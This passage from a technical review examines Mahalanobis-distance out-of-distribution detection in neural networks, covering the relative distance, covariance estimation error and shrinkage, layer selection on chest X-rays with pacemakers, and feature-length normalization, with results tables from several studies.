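| 50,000 | 88.59% | 82.20% | 66.19% |
| 500,000 | 99.96% | 85.71% | 53.10% |

The AUROC of the relative distance rose with accuracy and then leveled off. During BERT's fine-tuning, the AUROC of the plain score also fell, from an early peak of 77.49% to 55.87% at the end.

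That early peak was higher than the 72.04% that the relative distance reached at the end of training. Stopping early could in principle have beaten the subtraction, but the classifier was less accurate at that point, and someone without OOD examples wouldn't know when to stop. The relative distance is more practical because it gave its best results when the classifier was also most accurate.

Ren and colleagues don't explain the decline, but overfitting is one possible cause. When training accuracy is near 100% and test accuracy is 14 points lower, training features probably lie closer to their class means than test features do. The shared covariance would then be too small for new inputs, and dividing by it would inflate the noise in every direction. The subtraction would remove that noise in directions where the class means coincide.

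### How much there is to discard

The number of directions that must cancel is the number of features minus (K − 1), or zero if that is negative. It ranges from zero to over a thousand in the common benchmarks. The ResNet-50 results in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Linderman and colleagues. Each AUROC is an average over several OOD datasets.

| Classifier | Features | Directions that must cancel | Near-OOD, plain | Near-OOD, relative | Far-OOD, plain | Far-OOD, relative |
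|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 512 | 503 | 85.41% | 89.83% | 90.15% | 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 | 512 | 413 | 58.86% | 80.17% | 69.29% | 82.97% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,049 | 55.44% | 76.99% | 74.25% | 86.38% |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 768 | 0 | 78.97% | 80.03% | 92.57% | 92.59% |

On the vision transformer, the 1,000 class means can differ in all 768 directions, and the subtraction barely changed the result. The three ResNets improved on near-OOD data, as expected, but also on far-OOD data. Even on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the relative distance had an AUROC of 92.25%, against 90.19% for the plain score. The low-variance directions were sufficient to detect SVHN in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, but they aren't necessary. Here the relative distance used at most nine class-separating directions and did slightly better than the plain score, which used all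 512.

Subtracting the background can make detection worse on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier that sorts small crops of tissue images into dividing cells, cells that merely look like them, and other tissue. On the far-OOD data, which were cervical and breast cell samples with different stains, subtraction lowered the AUROC from 90.91% to 60.68%. With three classes, the relative distance can use at most two directions, which evidently missed most of what made these images unusual. The near-OOD images came from other tumor types, some of them from dogs, and in most cases also from different scanners or staining procedures. Their AUROC fell from 63.21% to 52.23%, so the method can also fail on data that researchers label near-OOD.

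Results on ImageNet models are mixed as well. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* reports the FPR at 95% TPR for 22 pretrained transformers. The subtraction lowered it for 17 of them on NINCO, but for only 12 on the texture photographs, a far-OOD set. On a large ViT, the FPR fell from 32.2% to 27.2% on NINCO and rose from 20.5% to 29.9% on textures. The NINCO and texture results fit the near-OOD and far-OOD explanation, but the results on SSB-hard, another near-OOD set, don't. The subtraction raised the FPR there for 17 of the 22 models, though often by less than two percentage points.

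The largest improvements came from models without a final round of training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For one such model, EVA02, subtraction lowered the FPR from 56.5% to 36.7%, averaged over five OOD datasets. In features not tuned to these classes, many of the between-class variances b_i are probably small, so the subtraction can reduce the contribution of those directions even when it can't cancel it completely. But the FPR of DINOv2, which learned its features without labels, rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.

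## Estimating the covariance from too few samples: a simulation study

The Mahalanobis score divides by estimated variances, and with too few training points some of the estimates come out much too small. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) studied the consequences on simulated data, where the true covariance is known. Their main setting had 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, roughly matching ResNet-101 features for one class of CIFAR-10.

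### New points lie farther away than training points

The simulation study drew n training points and n test points from the same d-dimensional Gaussian, with independent features of variance 1. It fitted a mean and a covariance matrix to the training points, then measured the Mahalanobis distance of both groups from the fitted mean. The test points were farther away on average. The gap grew with the number of dimensions and shrank with more training points.

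The training points' squared distances average exactly d, whatever the points' distribution. If x̄ is their mean and Σ̂ is their covariance matrix, the average of (x_i − x̄)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x_i − x̄) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ̂⁻¹Σ̂. That product is the identity matrix, which has d ones on its diagonal.

A new point played no part in the fit, and two errors raise its expected distance. The estimated mean misses the true one slightly, which multiplies the distance by (n + 1)/n. The inverse covariance is also too large on average. If a variance estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1, but its reciprocal averages 1.33. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, Σ̂⁻¹ averages n/(n − d − 2) times the true inverse. Together these give

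average squared distance of a new point = d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2),

provided that n is larger than d + 2.

The same result follows from a formula in *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* (Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford, 2016), which compares one patient's test scores with those of a control group. The squared distance of a new case follows a rescaled F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. Its mean is the expression above, after a small adjustment because the paper's covariance estimate divides by n − 1 instead of n.

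For d = 2,000, the formula gives an average squared distance of 3,336 at n = 5,000, 2,223 at n = 20,000 and 2,083 at n = 50,000. Maciejewski and colleagues concluded from their simulations that a detector could recognize OOD points only beyond an unsquared distance of 62 at n = 5,000 and 50 at n = 20,000. The square roots of the calculated averages at those sample sizes are 57.8 and 47.1. Both cutoffs lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the calculated average, just beyond almost all ID test points.

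Because of this gap, the threshold has to come from held-out ID data. At n = 5,000, a threshold that accepts 95% of the training points would be near a squared distance of 2,080 and would reject practically every new ID point.

The minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, made the gap larger. By default it uses only a little over half of the sample (Etherington, 2021, *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection*), so it estimates the covariance from even fewer points.

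### How much detection suffers

Errors in the estimated covariance hurt detection when they differ between directions. An error that multiplied every new point's distance by the same factor would not change the AUROC. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) shows that the largest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small. With 2,000 dimensions, 5,000 points and true variances that all equal 1, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.14 to 2.7. The distance then gives some directions about 20 times the weight of others, although their true variances are equal, and this adds noise to the score.

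We can calculate this loss for OOD points that have the same covariance as the ID points but a shifted mean. We define the separation as the difference between the average OOD and ID distances, divided by the standard deviation of the difference between a random OOD distance and a random ID distance. In high dimensions, estimating the covariance multiplies the separation by about √(1 − d/n). For d = 2,000, this factor is 0.77 at n = 5,000 and 0.98 at n = 50,000.

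Maciejewski and colleagues ran this experiment with a shift of 8 units. At n = 5,000 the OOD and ID test distances overlapped so much that they judged the two groups indistinguishable. Their measure of the difference, Welch's t-statistic, rose from 39 at n = 5,000 to 154 at n = 50,000. Most of that increase comes from using ten times as many test points, because the statistic grows with the square root of their number. Dividing by √n leaves separations of 0.55 and 0.69, which correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%, the same values as in the calculation above.

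Even with the true covariance, the AUROC would be only about 76%, because a shift of 8 adds 64 to the squared distance, while ordinary variation over 2,000 dimensions has a standard deviation of 63. Maciejewski and colleagues attribute the method's failure on near-OOD data to estimation error, but in their simulation this error lowers the AUROC by about five points, and most of the difficulty would remain with unlimited data. Ren and colleagues found the same kind of dilution in a simulation with one informative feature among 1,024.

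Larger differences between ID and OOD data overcome the estimation error. At a shift of 32 units, OOD points were clearly farther away than ID test points even with the smaller training sets. A difference in correlations had a similar effect. At n = 20,000 and a shift of 8, the t-statistic rose from 95 when all features were independent to 1,278 when 1,000 of the ID features had pairwise correlations of 0.5 and the OOD features had none. With these correlations, the ID data have a variance of only 0.5 in 999 directions, while OOD points have a variance of 1. Each of these directions therefore adds 2 on average to an OOD point's squared distance instead of 1, which raises the total by about 1,000 even without a shift.

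### Two classes and a matrix without an inverse

The Mahalanobis score failed most strikingly in a test with two ID classes, a shared covariance and an OOD cluster 8 units from the nearer class. Maciejewski and colleagues compared it with local outlier factor (LOF), which needs no covariance matrix. LOF measures how densely training points surround an input relative to how densely they surround its nearest neighbors. In 2,000 dimensions, with 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell to about 50%, while LOF's stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, LOF's AUROC hardly changed and the Mahalanobis score came close to it.

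The smaller training set is an extreme case. The 2,000 deviations from the two class means span at most 1,998 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The test is therefore weak evidence about how a detector would perform with two or three times as many points as dimensions. LOF's lead also can't come entirely from avoiding the covariance estimate, since even the exact covariance would give an AUROC of only about 76% for this shift.

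### Mixed results on CIFAR features

Maciejewski and colleagues then compared the methods on features from two trained networks, a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features and a DenseNet-169 with 1,664. In the table, "Diagonal" means a separate matrix for each class that contains only the variances of the individual features. The values are AUROCs.

| ID data and network | OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared | Per class | LOF |
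|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | Noise | 98.8% | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | Noise | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% | 73.4% |

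No version won everywhere. On both near-OOD pairs, the shared covariance did worst and the Euclidean distance beat it by more than seven points.

The shared covariance detected CIFAR-100 images less well than the per-class covariances did, and too few samples can't explain this. On the ResNet-101, the t-statistic for the gap between training and test distances averaged 40.1 with per-class covariances, 8.8 with the shared covariance and 8.9 with the Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance. Pooling the classes therefore removed the excess gap. The assumption of equal covariances and the weight on uninformative directions are more likely causes of the worse detection. The per-class results on the DenseNet-169 are hard to interpret, because 500 images per class can't determine a covariance matrix for 1,664 features.

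### When the sample is large enough

When K classes share a covariance, the inflation factor becomes (1 + 1/N_c) × N/(N − K − d − 1), where N is the total number of training points and N_c is the number in the input's own class. The table shows the results of this formula and the single-class formula for common settings.

| Features | Covariance | Training points | Dimensions | Inflation factor |
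|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, SwinV2-B | shared | 1.2 million | 1,024 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | shared | 50,000 | 512 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | shared | 50,000 | 2,048 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | per class | 5,000 | 512 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | per class | 5,000 | 2,048 | 1.70 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | per class | about 1,280 | 768 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | per class | 500 | 512 | no inverse |

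In the first row, sampling error raises the squared distance of a new input by about 3, which is negligible compared with its standard deviation of 45. The formula assumes Gaussian features and accounts only for error in the estimated mean and covariance, not for overfitting by the network.

The mixture models of Linderman and colleagues fit this pattern, since per-class covariances helped them on CIFAR-10 but hurt on ImageNet. Their method pulls each class's matrix toward the shared one, so the inflation in their models was probably smaller than in the table. Linderman and colleagues found that the class covariances differed by more than sampling error would produce, so the poor result on ImageNet doesn't mean that its classes have the same covariance.

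### Remedies and their costs

Pooling the classes is the cheapest remedy, at the price of ignoring these differences. If the pooled sample is still too small, shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one. Ledoit and Wolf use

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α m I,

where I is the identity matrix, m is the average eigenvalue of Σ̂ and α lies between 0 and 1. The eigen-directions stay the same, and each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αm. Small eigenvalues rise and large ones fall, and the matrix has an inverse even when Σ̂ doesn't.

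The best α is E/(E + V), where E is the expected squared error of Σ̂ and V is the squared difference between the true covariance matrix and mI, so α should be larger when Σ̂ is less accurate. Ledoit and Wolf estimate α from the training data alone, without OOD examples. Their method minimizes the error in the covariance matrix rather than the error in the Mahalanobis distance. *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (Gavish, Talmon and colleagues, 2019) derives a way of shrinking the eigenvalues that targets the distance itself.

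Shrinkage can also weaken a real signal. For true variances of 4 and 0.04, m is 2.02, and α = 0.1 raises the smaller variance to 0.238. A point one unit away in the narrow direction then scores 4.2 instead of 25. If the low-variance directions distinguish the OOD inputs, as they did for house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, strong shrinkage makes the distance less useful for detecting them.

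Many implementations just add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) adds 0.00001, which keeps the inversion numerically stable but hardly changes eigenvalues much larger than that. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) scale every feature to variance 1 and add a constant of 1, which ranks inputs exactly as shrinkage with α = 0.5 would. As the constant grows, the ranking approaches that of the Euclidean distance.

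A diagonal covariance matrix goes further and drops all correlations, leaving only d variances to estimate. *MMDCP* (2025) uses one per class for high-dimensional data. In the earlier example of a tilted cloud, a diagonal matrix gives the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score of about 1, instead of 0.5 and 50. Ledoit and Wolf warn that a matrix with a structure imposed this way may be very different from the true one.

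With very few examples, that loss can be worth accepting. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five or ten examples of each type of user request. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Dataset | Training points | Plain | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit-Wolf | Softmax confidence |
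|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| CLINC | 750 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| CLINC | 1,500 | 96.1% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

When the covariance matrix has no inverse, the plain version uses a substitute called the pseudoinverse. As *High dimensionality* (2019) explains, this measures distance only within the subspace that the training points span. Deviations outside that subspace don't affect the distance, and with 60 points, more than 700 of the 768 dimensions lie outside it. All three corrections clearly beat the plain version on the smallest samples, but the advantage had disappeared by 1,500 points.

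Talur and colleagues also separated the effect of the covariance from that of the fine-tuning. They kept the model trained on 60 ROSTD examples but computed the covariance from about 30,000. The AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.9%, and most of the gain came from the first 400 examples. The features were already good enough, so it was the poor covariance estimate that had limited detection.

Another option is to drop the directions with the smallest estimated variances, where a given error distorts the distance most. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) keep the highest-variance directions that together hold 99% of the variance. They lower this to 95% if the eigenvalue at the 95% mark is still at least 1% of the largest, because many noisy directions would otherwise remain. They tested the rule on three pretrained image models without fine-tuning, using four ID datasets with near-OOD and far-OOD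 data for each. The resulting score had a higher AUROC than both the plain Mahalanobis score and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, and tied in one. In the other, which used CLIP features with CIFAR-100 as ID data, the rule lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 98.6% to 98.3% and raised the FPR at 95% TPR from 5.8% to 7.1%. A similar cut had reduced performance more on Rippel and colleagues' factory images.

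The largest gains in *ReMaD* came on ImageNet, where far-OOD AUROC rose by five to eight points on all three models. Sampling error is negligible there, with over a million training images and at most 768 features, so dropping directions must have helped for another reason. Bolluyt and Comaniciu suggest that a pretrained model has many features that a particular dataset hardly uses.

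## Choosing the layer: chest X-rays with pacemakers

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation inside networks trained on chest X-rays. The score worked best at different depths for different anomalies. At the penultimate layer, where most people compute it, the score did little better than chance on both of their real tests.

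### Scoring after every module

The X-rays came from CheXpert, a large collection labeled with medical findings. Its label for support devices was too coarse for the study, so Anthony and Kamnitsas inspected half of the frontal scans by hand and noted which showed no device, some device or definitely a pacemaker. They then set up two tests:

- **Unseen pacemakers.** The networks learned to recognize pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from scans without any devices. The OOD data were scans with pacemakers.
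- **Unseen sex.** The networks learned the same task from men's scans only, again without devices. The OOD data were women's scans.

In each test, 80% of the ID scans served for training and 20% for testing, in five different splits.

Neither test involves a new diagnosis, since a patient with a pacemaker can be labelled as having an effusion or not, like any other patient. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) still counts an X-ray with implants as OOD for a model trained without them, because it comes from a group of patients missing from the training data.

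Anthony and Kamnitsas used a ResNet18 and a VGG16, an older convolutional design. They use "module" to mean a single operation, such as a convolution, a batch normalization (which rescales each feature) or a ReLU. After each module, they averaged every feature over all positions in the image and scored the image by the smaller of its Mahalanobis distances to the two class means. Their formulas use a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a shared one. This increases estimation error, though less with two classes than with the 100 in CIFAR-100. The score also omits the log-determinant term that separate covariances require.

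### Squares and rings

Anthony and Kamnitsas first tested on artificial anomalies. They trained a ResNet18 to tell scans with an enlarged heart from scans with a collapsed lung, and held out 10% of the scans as ID test data. For the OOD data, they pasted an artifact at a random position on copies of the held-out scans, so the two sets differed only in the artifact.

Gray squares covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image were easier to detect in earlier layers than in later ones, and larger squares were easier to detect than smaller ones. The AUROC at the last hidden layer was poor. With a white ring instead of a square, the AUROC peaked at a different depth. Fitting layer weights to either artifact, as in the 2018 ensemble, made detection of the other worse.

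Early layers are well suited to detecting the squares because each activation depends on only a small patch of the image, and the filters typically respond to edges and fine texture. The inside of a uniform gray square has no edges or fine texture. Suppose a texture filter's average activation is 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between ordinary scans. A square covering 10% of the scan removes the texture there, so the average falls to about 0.90. This drop of five standard deviations adds 25 to the squared distance. A square covering 5% adds 6.25.

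Later layers may lose this signal. Training lowers the loss only by separating the two diagnoses, and the total amount of fine texture may have little to do with either. Downsampling also discards the exact position of small details, and later layers can't recover a detail that is missing from an earlier layer's output. However, each activation in a later layer depends on a large region of the image, so it can reflect the shape of a whole object.

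The AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalization just before it. This may be because the features are averaged over positions. An edge filter gives positive values where the image goes from dark to light and negative values where it goes from light to dark. On opposite sides of an object, these values cancel in the average. If a ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, the positive ones remain, and the average measures how many edges the image contains. Batch normalization can't have this effect because in a trained network it only rescales and shifts each feature, which leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

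### The pacemaker and unseen-sex results

The table gives the AUROC for both real tests. "Equal sum" adds the scores of several layers without fitted weights. The best single layer is the one that worked best on the OOD test data, so its AUROC is what a perfect choice of single layer would have achieved.

| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Unseen sex, ResNet18 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
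|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| ODIN, tuned on OOD data | 66.1% | 70.3% | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis, equal sum | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Mahalanobis, equal sum without last layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

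At the last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis score was slightly worse than softmax confidence in all four columns. Someone who tried only that layer would conclude that the method doesn't work on these images, but another layer in the same network had an AUROC 17 to 21 points higher. On the ResNet18, removing the last layer's score from the sum raised the AUROC by six to seven points.

On the ResNet18, the AUROC peaked after module 51 for pacemakers and after module 44 for unseen sex. Neither is an early layer, and module 51 lies in the last of the network's four stages. An early filter may respond to a pacemaker's edges much as it does to those of ribs and collarbones, whereas a deeper activation can depend on the whole device. The best layer for detecting pacemakers is thus at a different depth from the best layer for detecting the squares, and neither is the penultimate layer.

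Even the best layers were far from reliable, with AUROCs of only 72% to 76%.

### One detector per branch

Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed running several detectors at once instead of choosing one layer. They cut each network at its downsampling steps into four branches and added up the scores within each branch, after putting them on a common scale:

M_b(x) = the sum over modules ℓ in branch b of (M_ℓ(x) − m_ℓ)/s_ℓ,

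where M_ℓ(x) is the Mahalanobis score after module ℓ, and m_ℓ and s_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of that score over the training set.

The scaling keeps a module with widely varying scores from dominating the total. Suppose two modules both have a mean score of 256, with standard deviations of 60 and 20. An input that scores 286 at the first module and 336 at the second is 0.5 standard deviations above the mean at the first and 4 above at the second. If the two scores are independent, the normalized total of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above its average, while the plain sum of 622 is only 1.7 standard deviations above its average of 512.

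With scores taken only after ReLUs, the ResNet18's four branches, from earliest to deepest, had AUROCs of 63.6%, 68.8%, 71.7% and 76.2% on pacemakers. The deepest branch slightly outperformed the best single layer. For unseen sex, the third branch was best, although it led the fourth by only 0.7 points in the version that also used the 2018 pixel step. On the VGG16, the deepest branch was best for both anomalies.

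Anthony and Kamnitsas combined the four branches by giving each branch's detector its own threshold and rejecting a scan if any detector rejected it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ID scans accepted and the share of OOD scans rejected. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Detector on the ResNet18 | Both anomalies | Unseen sex | Pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
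| Equal sum without last layer | 67.64% | 64.63% | 70.37% |
| Sum with fitted weights | 68.14% | 64.89% | 70.90% |
| Four branches | 71.40% | 67.26% | 75.16% |

They found the four thresholds by a grid search on the test anomalies and describe the result as a theoretical upper bound. The lead of about three points therefore shows that suitable thresholds existed for both anomalies at once. It is unclear how much of that lead would remain if they had chosen the thresholds in advance.

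### Layer weights on medical and natural images

Two 2026 papers use the Mahalanobis distance to compare layers on larger benchmarks. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, refitted the 2018 ensemble's layer weights with different OOD datasets. The weights favored shallow layers on tissue images, intermediate layers on images from gallbladder surgery, and deep layers on ImageNet. They differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, two near-OOD sets for the same ImageNet classifier.

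Their own detector, PRISM, avoids layer weights by joining the features before computing any distance:

1. Take features from layers spaced evenly through the network, average them over positions, scale each layer's vector to length one and join the results into one long vector.
2. Find the 512 directions in which the joined vectors of the training images vary most, and compute the usual Mahalanobis score within them, with a shared covariance.
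3. Compute the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside those directions.
4. Multiply the two numbers.

All of these steps use only ID data. The table compares average AUROCs. Mahalanobis++ uses only the penultimate layer and scales each feature vector to length one.

| ID data | Plain Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | 2018 ensemble, tuned on OOD data | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
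| Tissue images | 78.14% | 80.72% | 96.87% | 91.99% |
| Gallbladder surgery | 73.66% | 71.69% | 98.49% | 92.60% |
| Brain scans | 98.73% | 99.88% | 99.89% | 99.98% |
| ImageNet | 89.83% | 89.88% | 54.41% | 89.96% |

These averages include "extreme" OOD data where a benchmark has that category, so they aren't directly comparable with the near-OOD and far-OOD averages of other studies.

The tuned ensemble averaged 98.41% on the medical data but was close to chance on ImageNet. The benchmark's design also helped the medical score, because Gutbrod and colleagues split each OOD dataset into a validation part for tuning and a test part, so a detector can be tuned on the same kinds of anomaly it is tested on. PRISM was not tuned this way and still gained 11 to 21 points over Mahalanobis++ on the tissue and surgery images, though its earlier layers added almost nothing on ImageNet.

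The usefulness of the two numbers that PRISM multiplies also differed between domains. On the medical data, the part outside the main directions reached 95.72% alone, more than the full detector's 94.86%. On ImageNet it reached only 76.39%, compared with 89.94% for the Mahalanobis score within the main directions.

### Choosing layers from ID statistics

Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, select one intermediate layer with a statistic of the ID features and join it to the penultimate layer. For each layer they take the shared covariance matrix and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues,

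H = −(the sum of r_i ln r_i over all eigen-directions i),

where r_i is the share of the total variance along direction i. H is largest when the variance is spread evenly. They divide H by the number of features and pick the layer at which this ratio falls most from the layer before, on the reasoning that a sharp fall marks a point where the network compresses its features.

The ratio depends on the layer's width as well as on compression. When variance is evenly spread, H is the logarithm of the number of features, so the ratio is 0.048 for 96 features and 0.027 for 192. In a network whose layers widen with depth, the ratio can therefore fall without any compression. The vision transformer in the main test doesn't have this problem because its layers are all the same width.

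Joining features from different layers can reveal anomalies that adding up the layers' scores would miss. As in the earlier example of the tilted cloud, an input can look ordinary in each layer and still combine values that ID inputs almost never have together.

With ImageNet as ID data, the average AUROC over five OOD datasets rose from 89.82% for Mahalanobis++ to 92.18%. Most of the gain came from textures, where AUROC rose from 89.26% to 97.00%. On iNaturalist it fell slightly, from 98.76% to 98.43%. Performance dropped when Hossain and colleagues used three layers instead of two, then rose again as they added more.

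The longer vector also makes the covariance harder to estimate. On corrupted photographs, with an unevenly sampled version of ImageNet as ID data, the penultimate layer alone had an AUROC of 74.86%. Adding the selected layer raised it to only 76.09% with a pseudoinverse, but to 84.35% with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which stabilizes the covariance estimate.

*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes the layers of a pretrained transformer, using calculated importance weights, before computing the distance. In Hossain and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, it had the highest average AUROC, 94.30%, but it used fine-tuning on the ID data, which *MM++* did not. *TrustMix* (2026) also reports that intermediate features improve the Mahalanobis signal in deeper networks.

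### Center loss and a second layer

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested whether using center loss to train a network to form tighter classes helps detection. Center loss adds a training penalty on the distance between each feature vector and the center of its class. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined features from its second and fourth stages, so that the detector could use both texture and object features. Ray then scaled the combined features to length one, computed their Mahalanobis score, and fed it into a small learned network along with the similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax output.

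| Version | SVHN | Part of CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, center loss | 91.63% | 89.55% | 99.80% | 93.66% |
| Two stages, no center loss | 93.72% | 90.79% | 100.00% | 94.83% |
| Fourth stage only, center loss | 89.88% | 89.67% | 98.57% | 92.70% |

Ray concludes that center loss harms OOD detection and that the second stage helps. Both effects are about one point, and Ray measured each with a single training run per version. When Ray trained the first version with five random seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Either effect could therefore be due to chance differences between runs.

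Ray trained the learned network on SVHN images and noise as examples of outliers, which further complicates the result. The SVHN training and test images were separate but of the same kind. Leaving SVHN out of this training raised the average slightly, to 93.77%, although Ray's text describes the change as a decline. The experiment is thus weak evidence about the Mahalanobis score alone, and it doesn't test whether tight classes hurt detection when no outliers are available.

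### Evidence from other scores

Results are less consistent in studies that score each layer's features with something other than the Mahalanobis distance. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the energy score, which is the negative log of the sum of e^a over all activations a in a layer. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, the best hidden layer had an AUROC of 96.00% on far-OOD data, compared with 91.21% for the logits. They chose the layer in hindsight, and for some layers they also chose in hindsight whether high or low energy should count as unfamiliar.

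None of their three ways of combining the energies from all layers beat the logits on average, and they call layer selection unsolved. The logits could also be the better choice for near-OOD data. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet18, the best hidden layer reached only 71.57% on near-OOD data, compared with 80.91% for the logits.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) found that the final layer was usually the best single layer. The study computed softmax-type scores on CLIP and other pretrained models by passing each intermediate layer's features through the final classification or projection step. That step was trained for the last layer's features, which may explain why earlier layers did badly. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it uses class means and covariances computed from each layer's own features.

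Combining layers still helped one CLIP model. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the scores of several layers, always including the last, and chose the combination whose scores on unlabeled ID images were most concentrated. With ImageNet as ID data, this lowered the model's average FPR at 95% TPR from 42.27% to 30.70%, although the FPR on SUN, a set of scene photographs, rose from 37.41% to 45.58%. On a larger CLIP model, the average barely changed, from 37.16% to 37.09%.

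### Deciding without knowing the anomaly

ID data alone can't show which layer would reject the most anomalies, because a user can set a threshold at any layer that accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs. Choosing the layer requires examples of anomalies, and the best layer for those examples may be wrong for another kind of anomaly.

Layer weights can be fitted with stand-in outliers instead of real ones. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) fits the layer weights of its Mahalanobis ensemble using ID images with small adversarial changes, much as Lee and colleagues did in 2018. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi got unstable results with adversarial tuning, and the square and the ring show that weights fitted to one artifact can work badly for another.

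The other options use no outliers. A user can join a fixed set of layers as in PRISM, select layers by an ID statistic as in *MM++*, or normalize the layer scores and either add them up or give each its own threshold. Summing the scores and setting separate thresholds suit different anomalies. If any one of four independent detectors can reject an input, each must accept 98.7% of ID inputs for the system to accept 95%. The table shows the share of anomalies rejected at this 95% acceptance rate, assuming normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 90% at each layer the anomaly affects.

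| Anomaly affects | Best single layer | Sum of four scores | Any of four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer | 57% | 23% | 36% |
| all four layers equally | 57% | 98% | 81% |

Adding up the scores works best when an anomaly affects the whole network. If it affects only one layer, separate thresholds work better, but both methods do worse than a detector that happens to use that layer.

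## Normalizing feature length: a test on 44 ImageNet models

Even at a fixed layer, the Mahalanobis score can work well on one model and badly on another. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and a ViT-B16 trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization, classifies 84.5%. With the plain score at the penultimate layer, the FPR at 95% TPR on NINCO was 58.2% for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for the less accurate ViT.

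Müller and Hein linked this gap to the length of the feature vectors, which varies far more in SwinV2-B than it would under a Gaussian model. Their correction, Mahalanobis++, scales every vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians.

### Three checks of the Gaussian model

The detector assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance matrix. The first check uses the length of a feature vector z, written ‖z‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If z comes from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance λ_i along eigen-direction i, its squared length has

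mean = ‖μ‖² + the sum of λ_i,

variance = the sum of (2λ_i² + 4λ_i m_i²),

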